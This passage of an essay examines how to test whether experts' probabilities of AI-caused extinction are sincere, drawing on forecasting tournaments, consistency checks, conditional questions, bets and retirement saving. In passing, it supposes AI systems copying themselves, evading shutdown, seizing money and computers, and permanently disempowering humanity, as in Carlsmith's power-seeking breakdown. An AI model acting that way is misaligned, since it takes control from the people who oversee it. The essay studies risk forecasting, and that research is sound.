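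A fair test would also treat worried and dismissive people alike. The abstract reports both results for strong believers in AI risk but mentions neither for sceptics. Sceptics could also have inflated their confidence, by stating very low long-range probabilities or by underestimating how worried other people were, but these errors are hard to see in percentage points. Suppose forecasters are predicting a group's median, which is 3%, and everyone guesses halfway between that median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 20% will guess 11.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess 1.55%, which is only 1.45 points too low. The worried person's error is almost six times as large, even though both gave their own opinion the same weight. This could also help explain why the people who best predicted others' views tended to give lower estimates of risk.

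The scale matters just as much when a researcher asks whether disagreement grows with the horizon. These are the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI:

| Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |

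The gap between the groups' forecasts grows for later dates when measured in percentage points, as the inflation hypothesis predicts, but shrinks when measured as a ratio. Neither comparison settles whether the hypothesis is right, because the 2030 question offers almost no feedback on accuracy despite its early date. If humanity survives until 2030, a forecaster who said 0.02% will look no worse than one who said 0.0001%. Short-range questions would restrain exaggeration better if they were about events that could easily happen or not happen, because an extreme forecast would then have a real chance of being shown wrong.

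The tournament also paid for accuracy on short-range forecasts but not on people's own long-range estimates, so the two differed in payment as well as time range. If the worried participants gave moderate answers to the short-range questions, it may have been because they expected to be checked, because they expected to be paid, or because they had no unusual views about 2024.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research outside the usual journals, released two anonymous reviews of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The evaluators wanted more statistical measures and tests, which would have helped with the question of effect sizes. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare the report with the 2025 paper. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect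 the evaluators' comments, but the paper did not add the extra measures and tests.

### Expecting the danger late

The worried participants may have thought that nothing dramatic would happen by 2024. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. With both dates decades away, the two groups had little reason to disagree about the next two years. Karger also told Rodriguez that an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so people who expect very different futures can make the same short-range forecasts.

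The institute followed up on this possibility in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people, eleven roughly resembling each of the two invented experts.

The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20–25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end. They also agreed about much of the future. Both groups gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people at almost all economically valuable mental work by 2100.

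The organisers looked for short-range questions whose answers would bring the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that even the best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. One question was whether independent testers would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only about a 1% chance of a yes by 2030.

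The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The organisers asked about a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction and a collapse in both population and wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. If the sceptics thought the danger was the same every year, 30% over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100. Their estimate of 0.1% by 2100 was for a narrower set of outcomes, but the difference suggests they expect most of the danger to come later.

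This is good evidence that people can sincerely disagree about timing. It also counts against the view that the sceptics were understating the risk. Nobody will check a forecast for the year 3023, so a sceptic who wanted to sound dismissive could safely have said 1%. But a sceptic's reputation may rest on denying that the danger is near, in which case saying 30% over a thousand years would not harm it.

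The tournament's forecasts of economic growth also suggest that the disagreement was sincere. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. An expert who wanted to sound alarmed would gain little from predicting a boom. The experts seem to have expected AI to change the world far more than the superforecasters did, whether the changes were good or bad.

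A questioner can ask the worried expert when the danger will begin. Someone who sincerely expects it after 2050 should be able to say what will have changed by then and which signs would appear first. If the expert names no sign at any date, the forecast can't be checked against any evidence short of catastrophe.

### Who took part

Selection could produce the same pattern without any inflation. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asking its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts judged which were experts. In a comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes the report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider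 AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

If a tournament attracts experts because they worry about the distant future, their long-range forecasts will be high on average. Their short-range forecasts needn't be unusual, because the two kinds of forecast were barely related. But the most worried experts may have stayed out, Karger suggests, because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they didn't think the risks were serious, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

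The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Another commenter suspects that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon end. The commenter proposes giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Karger thinks the dropouts made it hard to measure changes of mind but didn't much affect the overall medians, because the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts.

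Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero. Most AI experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. A questioner therefore can't call an expert's 20% inflated just because the median expert said 3%. A superforecaster who states 1 in a billion may also have no more considered a belief than the graduates whose answers fell sharply when they saw a "1 in X" scale.

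Some of the variation reflects a general outlook. According to the institute's announcement, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. An expert known only for worrying about AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, so high answers to both suggest a sincere belief that the world is fragile. The same answers would be weaker evidence of sincerity from someone known for worrying about existential risks of every kind. The estimates should also rise together if AI makes the other risks worse, which it might.

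Finally, participants had less reputation at stake than experts do in public. One recalled that teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn, so anonymity may not have removed the wish to defend a side. But anonymity makes the tournament a weak test of how experts behave on television, because an expert who inflates their stated confidence only under their own name could have given honest answers at every horizon.

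### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

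Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
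| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have missed all four of these results, so they should not be counted as independent failures. The experts did not have better judgement about technology in general. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

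Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so a rule that never predicts surprises did well. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

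The most accurate forecasters didn't share a view about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. Karger had told Rodriguez in 2024 to expect a muddled result, partly because worried and unworried people had made such similar short-range forecasts. A questioner therefore can't use short-range accuracy scores to choose between the worried expert's 20% and the dismissive expert's 0.1%.

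The scores are evidence about calibration but not direct evidence about inflation, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it was sincere. Suppose an AI expert privately gave the olympiad result a 4% chance but stated 8.6% to sound impressed by AI. Because the result occurred, the inflated forecast would have scored better than the sincere one. A superforecaster who sincerely stated 2.3% would have scored worse than the expert would have with either number.

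The superforecasters' 2.3% also shows that people sometimes give extreme answers even when they expect to be scored. They knew that the question would resolve and that a low number could cost them money, so the most likely explanation is that they believed it.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would count against both groups' forecasts, especially the superforecasters', but a no would hardly distinguish them, since both groups thought it at least 91% likely.

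## Breaking the estimate into parts and checking that they agree

An expert who states a number for effect has to keep it consistent with every related answer. Suppose a questioner asks the worried expert, who says 20% in public, how likely rapid AI progress is, how dangerous it would be, and how likely AI is to cause some smaller disaster. The expert has probably never given these numbers publicly, so they may reflect private belief. If they imply a total near 5%, the questioner has found a contradiction without consulting anyone else or waiting to see what happens.

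Probabilities that one person gives at one time should obey a few rules:

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A longer period is at least as risky as a shorter one inside it | 20% by 2050, but 15% by 2100 |
| A broad event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes | 20% for a catastrophe caused by AI, but 15% for one from any cause |
| The overall probability lies between the lowest and highest figures for the possible scenarios | 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but 20% overall |
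| The overall probability is at least the chance of a warning event times the chance of catastrophe if it happens | A 10% chance of the event and 2% if it happens, but 0.1% overall |

### Slow and rapid progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of extinction estimates, is a co-author.

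In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists considered a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' median estimates without either assumption.

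| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Suppose one respondent gives 2% and 10% for 2100, and sees a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress. That person's overall estimate should be

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Different beliefs about the pace of progress would change the overall estimate, but if the estimate for every intermediate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall estimate must be too. An overall estimate of 20% would be inconsistent with these answers.

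The expert might reply that a moderate pace is the most dangerous. If slow progress has a 40% chance, and moderate and rapid progress 30% each, the probability of catastrophe under moderate progress would have to be 54% for the total to reach 20%. The expert might also be thinking of progress far beyond anything in the rapid scenario. The questioner should ask whether the scenarios leave anything out before calling the answers inconsistent.

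The dismissive expert can pass the range test and still fail the full calculation. Suppose this expert gives a probability of 0.05% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid, and 0.1% overall. The overall figure lies between the other two, but if the expert also gives rapid progress a 30% chance, it should be about 0.34%.

An expert could make a high overall estimate agree with its parts by claiming that rapid progress is almost certain, but that claim should also affect their nearer-term forecasts. The median panellist expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $35 billion in 2028 if progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 90% chance but forecasts $35 billion would need to explain why their forecast matches the median for slow progress.

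### Why group medians may not add up

Only an individual's answers have to obey this arithmetic. Here are three invented respondents, all perfectly consistent:

| | If slow | If rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 2% | 10% | 80% | 8.4% |
| Respondent B | 8% | 40% | 30% | 17.6% |
| Respondent C | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 30% | 8.4% |

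Anyone who combined the medians for the two scenarios would expect an overall figure of 4.4%, about half the real median.

The panel's published medians have the same peculiarity. If they came from one person who considered only the two scenarios, the figures for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, and the figures for 2100 would imply 38%. But both scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so their probabilities can't depend on the deadline for the catastrophe. This mismatch can occur even if nobody on the panel made a mistake.

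The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk by 2100 separately for each respondent, dividing their estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. A share above 100% would have exposed a contradiction in one person's answers, which the group's medians could have hidden.

### What would change the number

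McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find out which events would change their estimates of extinction caused by AI. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch is an event that might happen, with the estimate revised at the end of each path. The interviews lasted about an hour and went roughly as follows:

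1. The expert gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
2. The expert named events that would change this number a lot and were at least 10% likely. The interviewers at first asked about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon let experts propose their own years.
3. For each event, the expert gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They wanted to find informative questions, not to catch people exaggerating, but asking "What would change your number, and by how much?" also helps to expose a fixed one. Let U be extinction, and c an event that might come first. Then

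P(U) = P(c) × P(U if c) + P(not c) × P(U if not c)

Suppose the worried expert says 20%, but would raise that to 40% if developers caught an AI system seizing money and computers by 2030, which the expert thinks has a 25% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the expert must come down to 13.3%, because 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 13.3% = 20%. Someone defending a public position may readily agree to 40% but refuse to go below 20%, which is inconsistent because if bad news would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it.

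McCaslin and colleagues built one such check into their survey. If the probability of an event times the probability of extinction given that event exceeded the overall estimate for extinction, the program prompted the respondent to revise. For example, someone who says an event would make extinction ten times as likely can't give that event more than a 10% chance.

They also measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction would be removed, on average, by learning the answer to each question. Learning whether the event in the worried expert's example happened would remove about 7.5%, while an event that wouldn't change the estimate would remove none. Among eight superforecasters, the best question from the interviews averaged 6.3%, and the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites averaged 0.28%. Since even the best questions remove so little uncertainty, we learn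 very little when one question doesn't change an expert's estimate. But an expert who can't name any event that would change it is either extremely sure or not reporting a belief that responds to evidence.

The two camps differed about which events mattered. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. Such an event would multiply the estimated risk of extinction by about 1.9 for concerned experts, who put it at 16.8% on average, and by about 13 for sceptical superforecasters, who averaged 0.25%. One strong opinion can dominate averages in groups this small, but the answers suggest that at least some sceptics' low estimates were open to revision.

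An estimate that stays the same for months is weaker evidence of a fixed number, since honest forecasters often change their minds slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-level scale, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

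### What divided the two camps

The 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned participants and sceptics shows what a sincere disagreement looks like when people examine its parts. Over eight weeks, the two groups of 11 looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their views barely changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate did not cause all of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

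Most of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. The groups differed on four matters in particular:

- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant ability
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps.

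These answers fit the groups' overall numbers, which is some evidence that the participants meant what they said. An expert who states 20% by 2100 but agrees with the sceptics on all four matters would be much harder to believe. The sceptics were not indifferent to the risk, even though their numbers were low. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Whether their peers would change their minds by 2030 was a highly informative question for both groups, but this result is more ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the more likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted colleagues would signal new evidence, but allows that people may simply defer to their group. A questioner could distinguish these explanations by asking, "If you already knew all your colleagues' evidence, would your number still change when theirs did?" A yes would suggest that the expert is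 deferring to the group.

### Small disasters and large ones

Another way to break up the estimate is to ask about smaller disasters. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Someone who gave both answers would be predicting a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, which people can check against what happens. If the same person gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, they would be implying that the chance is about 3% if at least one such event occurs by then.

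The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) applies this idea to forecasts by AI models. It launched in September 2026 and covers losses of many sizes, up to the death of 10% of humanity. A loss can qualify by deaths or by equivalent damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks this range is useful because the smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks".

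The same ladder works with a human expert. Suppose the worried expert gives a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, and a 15% chance that it will kill at least a tenth of humanity. These answers are consistent, but they imply a 75% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity if it kills 100,000 people. Someone who expects a superintelligence to strike without warning could believe that, but then years without smaller disasters should reassure them very little. The questioner can ask whether they accept this.

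According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web, read sources and give short reasons for their forecasts every week. They can answer questions about many dates and sizes of loss without tiring. On 10 September 2026 the median of four models was:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
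| Catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

These medians rise with time and never exceed the figure for all causes. But the individual models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so each model's estimates should be checked separately, as a person's would be.

AI models have no career reasons to inflate their estimates, but they may reproduce numbers that people inflated. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models may agree only because they learned from much the same text.

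Researchers also know little about how well AI models answer conditional questions. When AIRO's models assumed faster progress than they expected, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. To check language models standing in for cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues varied the attacker's skill and the defender's readiness and looked at whether the estimates moved in the right direction. A questioner can run a similar check on a human expert by asking whether better safety rules would lower their estimate.

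### Steps that lower the estimate

Breaking an estimate into parts can distort it. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Superforecasters later estimated the same steps:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
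| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The table shows that the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest. But their overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. This gap could arise partly because these are group medians and partly because multiplying many steps tends to push estimates down. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

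Critics call this tendency the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an article from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, or at most 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's original figures then implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities from the start.

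When people multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, they may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, or overlook other routes to the same outcome. Small errors in the steps build up quickly. The forum author who got 42% by multiplying 11 probabilities must have put them at about 92.5% on average. If each had been 87.5%, the product would have been 23%.

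The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends the method, which he used to estimate whether cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival, would work. Yudkowsky had criticised that estimate. In a reply that appears in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman says he did estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before calculating what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks going through the steps makes people consider what has to happen. This seems right, and two failures don't show that the method usually fails.

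The choice of steps still affects the estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's breakdown for focusing on how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If five things must all go wrong for a disaster to happen, and each is 50% likely to go wrong, the chance of disaster is 3%, but if five things must all go right to prevent one, and each is 80% likely to go right, the chance is 67%.

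### Lists that raise the estimate

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to push its probability up. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by weighing the support for one description against the support for its alternative:

probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)

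Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 19, which gives a probability of 5%. If a questioner instead lists war, engineered disease, accidents and loss of control, each might have a support of 0.6. The total support for catastrophe is then 2.4, which raises the estimate to about 11%, although the event is the same. Listing ways to avoid catastrophe has the opposite effect. If it raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 19 to 30, the estimate falls from 5% to about 3%.

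Separate estimates for many risks can imply a high total probability. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such harm would be above 70%. The risks overlap, so the true total could be much lower, but an expert who answers 24 questions separately may not notice the combined probability their answers imply.

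Both invented experts can use these biases to defend their public numbers, the worried one by listing many routes to disaster and the dismissive one by listing many steps that must all happen first. The questioner should therefore choose the breakdown and give the same one to both.

### Careless answers and careful ones

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the expert may have been in a hurry or misread the question. The questioner should point out the contradiction and see which answer changes. A careless expert might lower the overall estimate or correct one of the parts. Someone protecting an estimate they have given publicly will keep it and adjust the parts until they fit, but a sincere person who trusts their overall judgement more than the details will do the same.

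The direction of the contradiction can help show which estimate is wrong, because the biases are predictable. If the worried expert multiplies a chain of steps and gets 8%, the method may explain the gap, since chains tend to push estimates down. If the expert lists every cause of catastrophe and the probabilities still add up to only 8%, the expert's 20% estimate is much more doubtful, since lists usually push estimates up. For the dismissive expert, a chain that multiplies to well above 0.1% is stronger evidence of a mistake than a list that adds up to the same figure.

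An expert who is good at arithmetic can still choose parts that agree with an exaggerated overall estimate. Suppose both experts privately put four steps at 90%, 40%, 35% and 40%, which multiply to about 5%. By changing the last three to 63%, 56% and 63%, the worried expert reaches 20% without giving any answer that looks extreme. The dismissive expert needs about 11%, 10% and 10% to reach 0.1%. The questioner can make this harder by asking for the parts before the overall estimate, and by including a step that will resolve within a year or two, so that a payment for accuracy gives the expert a reason to answer honestly.

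## Testing the number against bets and other choices

An expert whose estimate is internally consistent may still be unwilling to bet on it. To test this, a questioner can offer the expert a choice between two prizes, propose a bet, or ask how the expert saves and works.

### Choosing between two prizes

An equivalent-lottery question offers two ways to win the same prize. In the earlier example of a power cut that AI might cause by the end of next year, the expert chooses between winning $100 if the power cut happens and winning $100 if a spinner stops on red, which covers 10% of the dial. An expert who believes the power cut has a 5% chance should choose the spinner, and one who believes it has a 20% chance should bet on the power cut.

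The questioner then changes the size of the red area. The worried expert might answer like this:

| Red area | Choice | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Spinner | Below 20% |
| 1% | Power cut | Above 1% |
| 10% | Spinner | Below 10% |
| 3% | Power cut | Above 3% |
| 6% | Spinner | Below 6% |

Five choices have placed the expert's belief between 3% and 6% without the expert having to name a number. The dismissive expert, who says 0.1%, should prefer a bet on a spinner with 1% red to a bet on the power cut. If they choose the power cut, they are acting on a higher probability than the one they state.

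Because both options pay the same amount, a dislike of risk gives no reason to prefer either, which is an advantage over Brier payments. But many people prefer a known chance to an unknown one, so someone who believes the chance of a power cut is 12% might still take the 10% spinner. To check for this, the questioner can also offer a prize if the power cut doesn't happen. If the expert switches at 4% for the power cut and at 88% for no power cut, the two add up to 92% instead of 100%. The 8-point gap suggests that the expert dislikes unknown chances, and their belief about the power cut could be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

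In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy puts all the questions in one list. The spinner's chance rises from 0% to 100% down the rows, and people name the row at which they would switch to the spinner. In *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to paying for such answers, the experimenter draws one row at random and pays according to the choice made there. Any row might be drawn, so people do best by choosing honestly in all of them.

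A long list makes exaggeration cheap, though. If the worried expert believes 5% but claims to switch at 20%, only about 15 rows in 100 contain a wrong choice, and the expert loses about $1 on average when the prize is $100. Choosing to bet on the power cut over the 10% spinner in a single question would cost the same expert $5 on average. A questioner who already has a public number to test should therefore ask a few questions close to it. Raising the prize is another check, because a sincere expert's switch point should not move.

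These methods don't work directly for extinction. Nobody could collect a prize for it, so everyone should prefer the spinner, even with a red area of one in a billion. The questioner needs a substitute event whose outcome can be checked, such as the power cut, or an AI system seizing money and computers by 2030. The expert's choices then show how likely they think that event is. The questioner still has to ask how likely extinction would be if the event happened, and no prize can test that answer.

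### Bets on the end of the world

People can bet on human extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist up front. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and repays a larger sum if humanity survives.

Caplan (2017), an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, announced such a bet in January 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that escapes human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even if a disaster killed 99% of humanity. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

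We can work out how likely the end of the world must be for the pessimist to profit. Let k be the repayment for each dollar received, T the number of years, r the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and p the probability that the world ends in time. The repayment falls due with probability 1 − p, and its value today is k/(1 + r)^T. The pessimist gains if that expected cost is below one dollar:

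(1 − p) × k/(1 + r)^T < 1, or p > 1 − (1 + r)^T/k

With k = 2, T = 13 and no interest, the break-even probability is 50%. At a real interest rate of 3%, a dollar grows to $1.47 in 13 years, and the break-even probability falls to 1 − 1.47/2, or about 27%.

In Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 after inflation on the same date in 2030. That is a little under four years away, which makes the terms much harsher for the pessimist:

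| Real interest rate | Break-even over 13 years | Break-even over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |
| 10% | Profitable at any belief | 27% |

At 5.5% interest, $100 doubles in 13 years, so the first bet amounts to an ordinary loan at that rate. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% would have done well to take the pessimist's side even if he thought the world was perfectly safe.

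Neither bet would help with the worried expert, since someone who believes 5% and someone who believes 20% should both refuse. To tell them apart, a questioner could offer $100 now in return for $163 in 13 years, which puts the break-even probability at about 10% if the real interest rate is 3%. But if the expert's own rate is 4%, both should accept, because the offer is worth taking at any belief. The questioner would therefore need to know the expert's borrowing rate.

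Credit risk also makes it harder to infer either man's probability from the bet. If Yudkowsky saw a one in five chance of never having to repay in a world that survived, his break-even probability of the world ending, at 3% interest, would have been 8% instead of 27%. If Caplan saw the same chance of not being repaid, he would have lent on those terms only if he put the probability of the world ending below 8%.

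Small stakes also leave room for other motives. In a comment at Econlib (2010), Zac Gochenour guessed that $100 was less than half a day's pay for an academic, whose reputation was worth considerably more. A worried expert who believes 5% and accepts the $163 offer loses only about $5 in today's money, and may accept that loss to look sincere in public. Yudkowsky wanted to lose his bet. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world, so his acceptance shouldn't be used to infer a probability. A questioner would learn more from offering a larger bet in private.

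### Saving for a future that may not come

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their own view seriously. A related complaint is that people who expect catastrophe still save for retirement.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, a prominent pessimist, has stopped paying into his retirement account and puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Missing ten years of contributions costs him more than giving a number in an interview, and it is consistent with the odds he gives. But he leads an organisation that warns about AI, so telling a magazine about his retirement account also helps his cause.

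Elon Musk recommends much the same behaviour for the opposite reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk expects AI to create such abundance that savings won't matter. We therefore can't tell from a person's lack of retirement savings which of the two futures they expect.

A full one is poor evidence against a belief of 20%. Someone with that belief still has an 80% chance of growing old and needing money. How much less should they save? Here is a simple model, with invented figures. A person divides their income between spending now and spending in retirement, and gets less out of each extra dollar the more they already spend (their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending). If certain to survive, they would save 15%. A risk of extinction before retirement reduces the weight they put on retirement in proportion:

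| Believed chance of extinction before retirement | Share of income saved |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.7% |

The worried expert would save 12.4% if they believed the probability they stated publicly and 14.4% if they believed 5%. Children, debts and habit cause much larger differences, so nobody could tell from a bank statement which belief the expert held. Saving is useful evidence of belief only for people who claim very high probabilities.

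*How much money should we be saving for retirement* offers a rule of thumb that gives a similar answer. Under this rule, someone who sees an 80% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did) will *not* arrive before they retire would save 80% of what they otherwise would. In Annapurna's (2026) thread *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one commenter pointed out that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they would have their whole life ahead of them.

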